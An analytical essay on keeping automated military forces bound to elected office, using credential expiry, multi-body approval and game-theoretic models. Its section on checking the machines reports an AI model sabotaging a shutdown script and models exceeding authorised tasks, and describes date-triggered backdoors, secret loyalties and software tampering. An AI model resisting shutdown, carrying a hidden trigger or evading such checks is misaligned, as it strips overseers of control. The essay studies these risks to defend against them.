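A ruler who buys machines because he distrusts his police will want a say in whom the machines obey. If they obey him personally, losing an election does not reduce his power, but if lawmakers and designers tie them to the office, his command could end with his term. Most proposals for tying machines to the office copy what already happens when human soldiers get a new commander.

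### How command passes now

In the United States a president's term ends at noon on 20 January, under a constitutional amendment of 1933. Nobody has to concede, and the outgoing president doesn't have to sign anything. On paper there is always one commander after that, because if no new president has qualified, the vice president-elect acts as president, and if there is no vice president-elect either, the Speaker of the House is next in line.

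Control of some military technology already passes to the new president when the old one's term ends. An aide carrying a briefcase of nuclear war plans accompanies the president everywhere, and the president has codes that prove who he is. In January 2021, Donald Trump flew to Florida before the inauguration with an aide and a briefcase. His codes stopped working at noon on inauguration day, while a second aide waited in Washington with a briefcase for Joe Biden.

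American military officers swear an oath to support and defend the Constitution and make no promise to the president. Enlisted soldiers also promise to obey the president's orders, but only in line with regulations and military law. In August 1934, German soldiers had to swear unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name, and some officers later gave that oath as their reason for not joining plots against him.

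Finally, soldiers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders. American military law punishes disobedience only when the order was lawful, and obedience is no excuse if any person of ordinary sense would have known that the order was unlawful. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai in 1968, even though he claimed he was following orders. But military courts presume that orders are lawful, so a soldier who refuses one does so at his own risk. Unlike an order to shoot prisoners, an order to guard the building where officials are counting votes is not plainly unlawful, even if the ruler's real aim is to stop the count.

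A machine could easily switch to a new commander on a fixed date, since that takes only a reliable clock and a way to check who is giving orders. An oath would not bind it, but its designers could rank the constitution above any person's commands. Refusing unlawful orders is much harder because the machine has to recognise them. Soldiers are generally expected to refuse only orders that are obviously unlawful. A machine built to the same standard would refuse to shoot prisoners but would obey an order to surround the electoral commission.

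### Command authority that expires

Control of drones and robots could work like the nuclear codes. They would accept orders only from someone with a valid digital credential, and every credential would expire at the end of the term of office. The winner of the election would then receive a new one.

With an expiring credential, delay no longer helps the loser. If the machines obey the incumbent until somebody tells them otherwise, he can keep them by doing nothing, but if his credential expires, he has to get someone to issue him another. In the earlier example, a ruler whose army would win 95% of the time valued fighting at 75 and living under his rivals at 30. If the machines stood down at noon and his chance of winning fell to 40%, fighting would be worth 20 and he would leave.

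An outgoing ruler still has command until his credential expires at noon on the last day of his term. American presidents have about eleven weeks between the election and the end of the term, so one who will lose his credential in January can order arrests in December. His authority to use machines inside the country might therefore have to lapse earlier, perhaps on election day, after which he could use them there only with other people's consent. Defence against foreign attack would have to continue under standing orders, because an enemy would know to the minute when automated defences were due to stand down.

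Forethought tentatively suggests a stricter rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. They could fight abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, but only the human army would deal with an insurrection. A government would then still need soldiers to use force against its citizens, and soldiers' refusals to do that have decided disputed elections. The exception for invaders is a weak point because rulers often call protesters foreign agents, as Lukashenko did in 2020. The weapons would need some way to tell that such a claim was false.

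### Approval by several bodies

Forethought also recommends that no single person command enough machines for a coup. One option is to put junior officers in charge of small groups of weapons, so that a general can use them only through human subordinates. Another is to let large groups of weapons act together only on orders that several people have approved, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

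Suppose five bodies decide who holds the command credential: the electoral commission, the supreme court, the legislature, the national auditor and a council of senior officers. A beaten ruler has a 20% chance of capturing each of them through bribes, threats or friendly appointments, and capturing one makes it no easier to capture another. If any three can award the credential, he needs at least three. The probability that he gets them is

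10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three bodies out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. The rule fails about 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% if one body decided alone.

If all five bodies have to agree, the ruler needs to capture every one of them, and the risk falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But a single captured body can then stop the lawful winner from getting the credential, and the chance that the ruler captures at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

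| Approvals needed | Chance that the loser can award himself command | Chance that he can block the lawful winner |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 20% | 20% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |
| Any of these, if the bodies always fall together | 20% | 20% |

The harm from blocking depends on what the machines do without an approval. If they keep obeying the incumbent, requiring all five bodies to approve is a bad rule, because he can keep the army by capturing just one. If his credential has expired and the machines stand down, he gains much less by blocking, though he may still prefer idle machines to ones his rival commands.

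A country could also set different thresholds for different decisions. Forethought suggests that larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvals. Three bodies out of five might be enough to transfer command, while using the machines against people at home would require all five. A ruler who had captured three bodies would then hold the credential but couldn't use the machines to clear a crowd from a square. One stubborn or captured body could also stop a lawful government from using the machines against a real insurrection, but that government would still have its police and soldiers.

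These low percentages rely heavily on the assumption that the captures are independent. A party that wins a huge majority and fills every post with its own people has in effect turned five bodies into one, and the risk is then 20% however many bodies must agree. Partial overlap also raises the risk. If there is a 50% chance that capturing one body means capturing all five, the loser can award himself command about 10% of the time even when all five have to agree, some 300 times as often as with independent bodies. If he already controls two of the five because he appointed their heads, he needs only one of the other three, so the three-of-five rule fails 49% of the time.

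Who appoints the bodies' members, and when their terms end, may matter more than how many bodies there are. One body whose members the opposition chooses is a stronger check than several whose members the president chooses. Five bodies that all take advice from the same AI system might also provide no more of a check than one.

### Machines that put the law above their commander

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents working for a government should be loyal to their superiors only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their boss into trouble. A human official, unlike an AI agent, may also go to prison for breaking the law, and fear of that is one of the strongest restraints on officials.

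O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate laws into code rule by rule, as legal scholars once imagined, because current AI systems can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. They want the law to keep AI agents out of certain government jobs unless the agents have been shown to follow the law rigorously. They also raise the possibility of chips that run only certified agents, and of courts setting aside directives from AI henchmen.

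It is hard to say what such a machine should do when the law is unclear, as it will be when two people claim to be president. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule if no judge were bribed or intimidated, since a judge's corruption doesn't make an act legal. But many rules that bind a president never come before a court, so there may be no ruling to predict.

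Relying on courts also makes judges very powerful. Forethought points out that if machines obeyed whatever a committee or court said the rules meant, its members could stage a coup themselves. Soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed to be the legislature and the government as well, but fully obedient machines would not. Forethought suggests having the machines predict what the committee would say if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith, though it concedes that this is less well defined. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a smaller version of the problem, in which a single district judge could change how every government machine interprets the law. They propose randomly chosen panels of judges from around the country.

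A president can also interpret the law, and in the United States his interpretations bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require machines that sometimes reject those interpretations. The answer could decide a disputed election, because a president who claims to have won will interpret the law to support his claim.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to an AI system. The commander's intent is also a problem, because sending robots to the electoral commission is lawful if the purpose is to protect the count and a crime if the purpose is to stop it, and the order may be worded identically in both cases.

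### Two presidents on the same day

In December 2010, Côte d'Ivoire's electoral commission announced that Alassane Ouattara had beaten the sitting president, Laurent Gbagbo, by about 54% to 46%. The Constitutional Council, led by an ally of Gbagbo, then cancelled votes from parts of the north and declared Gbagbo the winner with 51%. The United Nations, which had a mandate to certify the result, confirmed that Ouattara had won. Both men took the presidential oath on 4 December. The army's leaders continued to support Gbagbo, and about 3,000 people died before Ouattara's forces, with French and UN help, captured him in April 2011.

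If Gbagbo's army had consisted of machines, the outcome would have depended first on who certified the winner. Under Ivorian law, the Constitutional Council had the last word. Machines that predicted how the court would rule would have fought for Gbagbo, because the Council was the court. Machines that interpreted the law themselves might have found the argument made by Ouattara's side, that the Council could annul an election and order a new one but couldn't name a different winner. If there had been five certifying bodies, the commission and the UN would have backed Ouattara, the Council would have backed Gbagbo, and the other two would have decided the outcome.

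A machine would accept any valid certificate of who won, even one that human soldiers would find unconvincing. Rulers would therefore have more reason to bribe or threaten the certifying bodies. If that raised the chance of capturing each body from 20% to 30%, a rule requiring certification by three of five bodies would fail 16% of the time instead of 5.8%.

One partial remedy, well suited to machines, is for them to refuse any certificate unless its total matches the tallies that polling stations published on election night. This would have been an obstacle for Maduro in 2024, because his officials never published such figures, while the opposition posted most of the tallies itself. It would not help in an election like Tanzania's in 2025, where the main challengers couldn't run and the fraud didn't depend on the count.

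The binding also depends on who can update the software. In a disputed election, the incumbent's defence ministry probably still runs the servers. It could extend the incumbent's credential or drop a hostile court from the list of certifying bodies, and call the change a security patch. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and keeping it in several safe places, so that people can check later whether anyone has altered the model. A country could also freeze the software between the election and the handover, unless most of the certifying bodies approved a change. Urgent repairs would then have to wait for approval, and if enough of those bodies were captured, they could leave a known security hole open for weeks.

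Until somebody settles the dispute, the machines should do as little as possible. They could keep guarding borders and bases under orders given before the vote, but accept no domestic orders from either claimant and stay away from the courts, the legislature and the broadcaster. Human police would keep order. Each claimant could then rely only on the people he could persuade, much as he would today.

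This isn't neutral if one claimant has many more human soldiers, as Gbagbo did. It also has to cover every machine. Davidson warned that a tenth of the forces might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis, and a presidential guard with its own robots could easily be that tenth. Without a deadline, a claimant who expects to lose will try to prolong the dispute. Naming an acting president in advance, as American law does, removes much of the benefit of delay.

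### Checking what the machines will do

All of this assumes that the machines do what their instructions require. Forethought wants developers to publish those instructions in a model spec, a document describing how an AI system should behave. For military systems, the public would see a redacted version, and several separate parties would see the whole text. Independent groups would then test the machines in a very wide range of situations, including absurd ones, since nobody can foresee every kind of disputed election.

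A published document can't reveal a secret loyalty, so auditors also need to examine the system itself. In a 2025 experiment that Forethought wants to build on, Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This supports giving auditors deep access, although a plotter would presumably hide a loyalty more carefully than researchers setting a test.

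An earlier experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues is more worrying where command changes hands on a fixed date. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In principle, somebody could build a machine that passes every test until noon on 20 January and then obeys someone other than the election's winner.

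AI systems can also exceed their authority when nobody has planted anything in them. A developer might find in testing that a new model usually keeps to its authorised tasks but sometimes goes beyond them. The developer could delay release until it fixes the problem. But a government under pressure might deploy the model anyway, even though automated forces need to obey a stand-down order very reliably.

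Suppose each of 10,000 drones has a one in a thousand chance of ignoring the order. If they fail separately, about ten keep flying, and human soldiers can deal with those. If they all run the same software and fail for the same reason, there is a one in a thousand chance that all 10,000 keep flying. Buying from several suppliers helps for the same reason that having independent certifying bodies does.

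As a last resort, Forethought proposes a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it works whatever the neural network does. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, although it had been told to allow the shutdown. The model may have been trying to finish its task, but a commander can't rely on a switch that the machine can disable. A plotter could also use the off-switch to disarm the lawful president, so it needs several keyholders too.

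### Would a government accept machines that can refuse?

Current rules on autonomous weapons focus on how much control humans have and barely address who those humans are. The Pentagon's directive, as revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A system controlled by a commander who has lost an election can meet that requirement. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but that convention doesn't cover riots and other internal disturbances. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

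A dispute in 2026 showed how one government reacted when a supplier set limits. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the company objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. They also told every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts.

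In August that court ruled for Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found the designation invalid under the statute and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a different statute. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The court didn't require bad intent on the developer's part.

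The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the appeals court still found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates.

Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. In the meantime, the Pentagon has stopped using the company's products.

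The ruling is about purchasing and doesn't require anyone to build machines that obey unlawful orders. A machine that refused only unlawful orders would meet the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses". But the court accepted that a model's ability to refuse can be a good reason to exclude its supplier, and a law-following machine has that ability by design. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If Anthropic is right, other suppliers have a reason to sell machines that refuse less.

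The government has a serious argument for keeping control of automated forces away from their suppliers. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* likewise holds that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the people. If a company could switch off an army, voters could not take that power away in an election, as they can with a president. This is a good reason to set the limits by law rather than by contract. By the same argument, the machines should stop obeying a president when his term ends.

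### Rewriting the rule and declaring an emergency

A ruler who can't get around a safeguard may be able to abolish it. Forethought acknowledges this but hopes that contracts will be harder to remove, because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. In 2026, however, the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic instead of changing its terms. A statute is somewhat safer, but a ruler with a loyal majority in the legislature can repeal it, and a ruler without one can have a new force built that the statute doesn't cover.

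Forethought has a better reply: many people would seize power only if they got the chance without having to work for it. A ruler who has to repeal a law, replace the auditors and install new software needs to plan his coup well ahead and persuade many people to help, and others can see each step. In Fearon's theory, elections work partly because everyone notices when one doesn't take place. A public rule that command expires on a known date could work in the same way. Citizens would be warned if they saw their president extend his own credential in October, but they might not notice a quiet change in the software.

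That warning is useful only while enough people can still act on it, so the rule has to be in place before machines make up most of the force. Starting early also helps politically, because parties that don't yet know who will win the next few elections have much more reason to bind the winner than a party that already commands a loyal robot army.

Emergencies are harder to deal with because some are real and leave no time to consult five bodies. Defence against foreign attack, such as a missile strike, therefore has to run on standing orders. In a domestic emergency, a country might let the president use machines on his own authority for 48 hours, or longer if the legislature renewed the permission. But 48 hours is a long time in a disputed election. The crowd in Belgrade took the federal parliament in an afternoon, and a president with unrestricted use of the machines for two days could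 have arrested its organisers and most of the legislature.

An emergency power should never allow machines to operate around the body that can end the emergency. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members voted to end it. Some members climbed over fences to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 who had reached the chamber voted to end it. Yoon gave way before dawn. A cordon of machines might have kept the members who climbed the fences out.

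The safest rule would allow no emergency exception for the domestic use of automated forces, and would leave insurrections to human police and soldiers. This would slow the response to a real insurrection and put more officers in danger. A government with a large human force can accept this, but the exception will become harder to refuse as machines replace its police.

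## Which reasons for changing rulers by election survive

A ruler who gets rid of every rule that binds his machines might still have a reason to hand over power. Suppose a few people command machines that always obey, so that neither the size of a crowd nor the size of a vote affects who would win a fight. A theory of why rulers leave after losing elections still applies in such a country only if the person who commands the machines would lose something by staying.

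### A beaten ruler's choice

In a hypothetical country, two parties compete for a prize worth 1 in every term. The winner of each election takes 0.6 and the loser takes 0.4. Both parties value each term at 90% of the one before it, and each has an even chance of winning each future election.

A ruler who has just lost gets 0.4 this term if he steps down. After that he expects 0.5 per term, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5 to him today, so stepping down is worth 4.9. If he fights and wins, he keeps the whole prize every term, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If his chance of winning is p and fighting reduces his payoff by 1, fighting is worth 10p − 1. By Przeworski's condition, he complies if democracy is worth more to him than rebellion, which here means p is below 0.59.

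If a ruler lost the election by 55 to 45 and weapons are equal, the contest formula puts his chance of winning a fight at 0.45. Fighting is then worth 3.5, so he leaves. If his weapons are ten times as effective, his chance is 0.89 and fighting is worth 7.9, so he stays. He would leave only if the fight cost him at least 4.0, as much as the prize for four terms. Machines could also reduce the cost of fighting. If it fell from 1 to 0.2, a ruler with just over a 51% chance of winning would fight.

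Even if the winners promised that he would win every later election, stepping down would be worth only 0.4 + 5.4 = 5.8, and he would still fight. If each winner took the whole prize, he would agree to sit out one term only if he expected to win about 88% of the elections after it. Elections could continue on those terms, but they would rarely remove him. If he expects prison instead of a share of the prize, stepping down is worth nothing, and he fights whenever his chance of winning is above 10%.

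### Votes and crowds that no longer threaten anyone

In Londregan and Vindigni's theory, turnout indicates how many people would volunteer to fight for each party, but an army of machines needs no volunteers. Suppose the Reds, who lost by 1.8 million votes to 2.2 million, own 20,000 armed drones and the Blues own 5,000 equally good ones. The Reds would win a fight 80% of the time, regardless of turnout. Both sides could still be overconfident and start a war by mistake, perhaps more easily than before, because neither can see how good the other's software is. An election wouldn't correct that mistake, and they would learn more by inspecting each other's arsenals.

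The citizen in the capital marches only if she thinks a protest has more than a one in three chance of success. If no crowd can unseat the ruler, that chance is zero whether the vote was 60 to 40 or 90 to 10, so she stays at home even though she has learned from the count how many people agree with her.

This can happen even if the machines aren't invincible. In the example based on Little and colleagues' model, leaving was worth 0.4 to the incumbent, and staying was worth 1 minus 0.01 for each 1% of potential protesters who turned out. If machines halve that deduction, staying is worth 0.5 even when every potential protester turns out, so she never leaves.

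A few people might still be able to unseat the ruler. Fearon points out that his model also allows outcomes in which one organised group gets paid and everybody else gets nothing, as in dictatorships that depend on the army and large landowners. The fewer people it takes to unseat the ruler, the more each of them can get. In the earlier example, the ruler could give away at most 90 out of 100. If unseating him took the three companies that maintain his machines, each could get 30. The companies can also tell each other when he cheats them, so they wouldn't need an election to find out.

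In Levine and colleagues' model, if only the incumbent is willing to fight, the opposition concedes and the incumbent stays in office without a real election, though perhaps after one held for show. Each party is willing to fight if its ratio of benefit to cost is above a threshold, typically 1, that varies with how much damage people expect.

Suppose government is worth 30% of national income, each side would have a 10% chance of winning with no effort, and a dollar spent on fighting does about twenty dollars of damage. If force costs the incumbent half as much as it costs the opposition, his ratio is 0.28, so he holds a real election. If it costs him a tenth as much, his ratio is 1.27 and he would fight, because he is more likely to win and a discouraged opposition does him less damage. The opposition's ratio is 0.04 in both cases, so it would not fight. In the second case, the country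 therefore stays peaceful but the ruler never changes.

Elections may not disappear quickly. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* finds that when countries left democracy between 1960 and 2010, broad political participation was already declining, and competitive elections were the last feature to disappear. A country that still holds competitive elections may therefore have already lost much of what supported them.

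### Rivals with machines of their own

The turn-taking view does not depend on crowds, so if two parties each controlled some automated force, the loser of an election could still have a good reason to leave office. In the illustration, a party with more than a 59% chance of winning a fight would refuse to leave after losing an election, so both parties' chances must lie between 41% and 59%. If the cost of fighting is only 0.2, that range shrinks to between 49% and 51%. The cost might be that low if drones fought only other drones over empty fields, so turn-taking could be less stable between parties with robot armies of nearly equal strength than between parties with human ones.

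The balance also has to last through a term in office. A government that starts level with its rivals and buys enough machines to gain ten percentage points can ignore its next election defeat. Przeworski's point about residual control is that whoever governs can use the power to weaken the other side. This applies strongly here because a government can buy machines much faster than it can win over an officer corps.

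*A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* includes a proof that a leader respects elections only if a leader who defied one would face coups. In the model, only coups reduce what the leader and his rival have to share. If a defiant leader can buy his rival's loyalty, there is as much to share as under democracy, and he needs to give the rival only enough to prevent a coup. The rival gets at least that much under democracy, so the leader can't gain by leaving office.

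A ruler with a robot army might not be secure either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that outsiders could take over automated forces through political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders or cyber-attacks. But this danger gives a beaten ruler a reason to leave only if leaving reduces it. Suppose there is a 10% chance each term that somebody seizes the machines and shuts out both parties for good. If the risk is the same whether he fights or leaves, fighting is worth about 3.7 to him and leaving about 2.5, so he stays. If the risk arises only when he defies the election, perhaps because doing so angers the engineers, leaving is still worth 4.9, so he leaves.

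### Could surveys replace votes?

Przeworski thinks elections inform everyone "who would mutiny and against what". Where nobody can mutiny successfully, this information is no longer a warning. A ruler might still want to know which hospitals have no doctors or which governors steal, but he could find that out from surveys or surveillance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that states that rely on AI will get better at anticipating resistance and stopping it in advance. Fearon concedes that a public could in principle "speak" through polls. He contrasts his own definition of democracy with that of the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who considered elections only one way to find out what the people want.

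Votes probably give a ruler better information than polls in some respects. A secret ballot protects people who would lie to a pollster if they thought he worked for the secret police. An election also reaches people whom a survey would miss, and officials can't easily hide an unwelcome result from the ruler if they have to publish it. But the ruler could read the result and stay in office anyway. Voters might then stop taking part honestly, which would make his information worse.

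That loss would have to be very large to make him leave. With the better weapons, fighting is worth 3.0 more to him than stepping down, equivalent to 0.3 per term. So what he learns from elections he obeys would have to be worth almost a third of the prize each term, on top of what surveillance could tell him. It is hard to think of a grievance that a ruler who fears nobody would value knowing about that much.

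Rulers therefore don't need elections for information, since surveys could provide it, but citizens still have a use for elections. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989 and reported widespread discontent to the party's leaders, who did little about it. An election lets citizens replace a ruler who knows what is wrong and won't fix it, but that gives the ruler no reason to hold one.

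### People's work

A ruler whose machines can defeat any crowd may still need people to grow food, treat patients and run the power stations. If they refuse to work for a usurper, there is less for him to take. A ruler with an 89% chance of winning a fight would leave if he expected refusals to destroy at least 34% of the prize in every term, starting with the current one. If machines produced 80% of the prize, even a complete and permanent strike would destroy only 20%. Fighting would then be worth 6.1, and he would stay.

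Strikes also have to last longer than one term. He would lose less than 1 from a total strike lasting a full term, which isn't enough, and the strikers would go hungry long before he did.

*Gradual Disempowerment* compares states run by AI to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. It argues that a state that doesn't need people to take part has less reason to make concessions to voters and loses less by cutting back civil liberties. *Position* (2026) likewise argues that governments lose their incentive to look after citizens if they raise most of their money from AI capital, and that a tax on AI use should be passed before that happens.

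*Position* overstates its evidence when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudi and Omani citizens live fairly comfortably but can't vote out their rulers, which is closer to the outcome von Knebel expects from automation. Norway is a counterexample because it found oil when it was already a stable democracy and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens' work, so it can't show what happens when a government needs neither their taxes nor their work.

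*Algorithmic A-Legality* claims that the people with the most political influence are already likely to pay less than their fair share of tax. If so, governments don't simply listen to whoever funds them, and a change in the tax base might matter less than *Position* predicts.

Przeworski found that democracies in countries with incomes below $1,000 per person lasted about eight years on average, and that none had ever fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1976. This may be because rich economies rely on skilled people whom a ruler can't easily force to work well, in which case automation would remove that protection for democracy. Or it may be because losing an election is bearable when the loser's share of income is comfortable. In that case, even a fully automated country would keep some protection as long as losers got a share.

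### Conscience and law in a small command

The argument that everyone has an equal claim to a say in government has no premise about armies, so automated force doesn't weaken it as a justification. Its practical effect depends on whose behavior it has to change. The ruler with the better weapons would leave out of conscience alone only if defying the vote troubled him by more than 3.0, which is equivalent to losing the whole prize for three terms.

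Other people's consciences help only if those people can stop the machines. Suppose each of ten operators has a 30% chance of refusing to help a ruler who lost the election, they decide independently, and any one refusal is enough to stop him. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. With three operators it is 66%, and with one it is 30%. These chances are lower if he chose the operators for their loyalty. So this reason depends on several people having a veto, on some of them accepting the winner's claim, and on the ruler not having picked them.

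Building the law into the machines lowers a ruler's chance of winning once his term ends, but a ruler who already has an 89% chance won't agree to it. Before the machines arrive, a law that binds everybody is worth 0.5 per term, or 5 in total, to a party with even chances in every election. Suppose that without this law, whichever party first commands the machines keeps power for good, which is worth 10, and each party loses 1 in the takeover. A party that thinks it has a chance h of being first expects 10h − 1, so it prefers the law only if h is below 60%. A party that is far ahead in the polls just before the army buys the machines may well refuse.

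### Do these reasons require an election?

A reason for a ruler to leave isn't always a reason to let voters choose his successor.

| Possible reason to leave | Condition, using the illustrative figures | Does it require voters? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals control machines too | Each side would win a fight 41–59% of the time | Only if the rivals can't enforce a simpler deal |
| Votes reveal grievances | The information is worth 0.3 per term and surveillance can't supply it | Yes |
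| The ruler needs people's work | Lasting refusals would destroy at least 34% of the prize | No, strikers could demand something else |
| Commanders' consciences | People with a veto accept the winner's claim | Yes, if they believe everyone should have a say |
| Law built into the machines | Parties agree while each has less than a 60% chance of commanding them first | No, the law could name any successor |

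In *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, voters work better than a coin toss because they don't forgive a leader who ignores a defeat. Automated force could remove that advantage. Two rivals might program their machines to attack whoever ignored the coin toss, and lock the software so that neither could call off the attack. A software fault could start a war, but the threat would be credible without voters, and the rivals would no longer need elections to keep their bargain.

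Several reasons that are each too weak to make a ruler step down can also be enough together. Suppose stepping down is worth 4.9 to him. If rivals who own some machines reduce his chance of winning a fight from 89% to 70%, and the fight still costs him 1, fighting is worth 6.0 and he stays. If his chance remains 89% but strikes raise the cost to 2.2, fighting is worth 6.7 and he stays. If both happen, fighting is worth 4.8 and he leaves.
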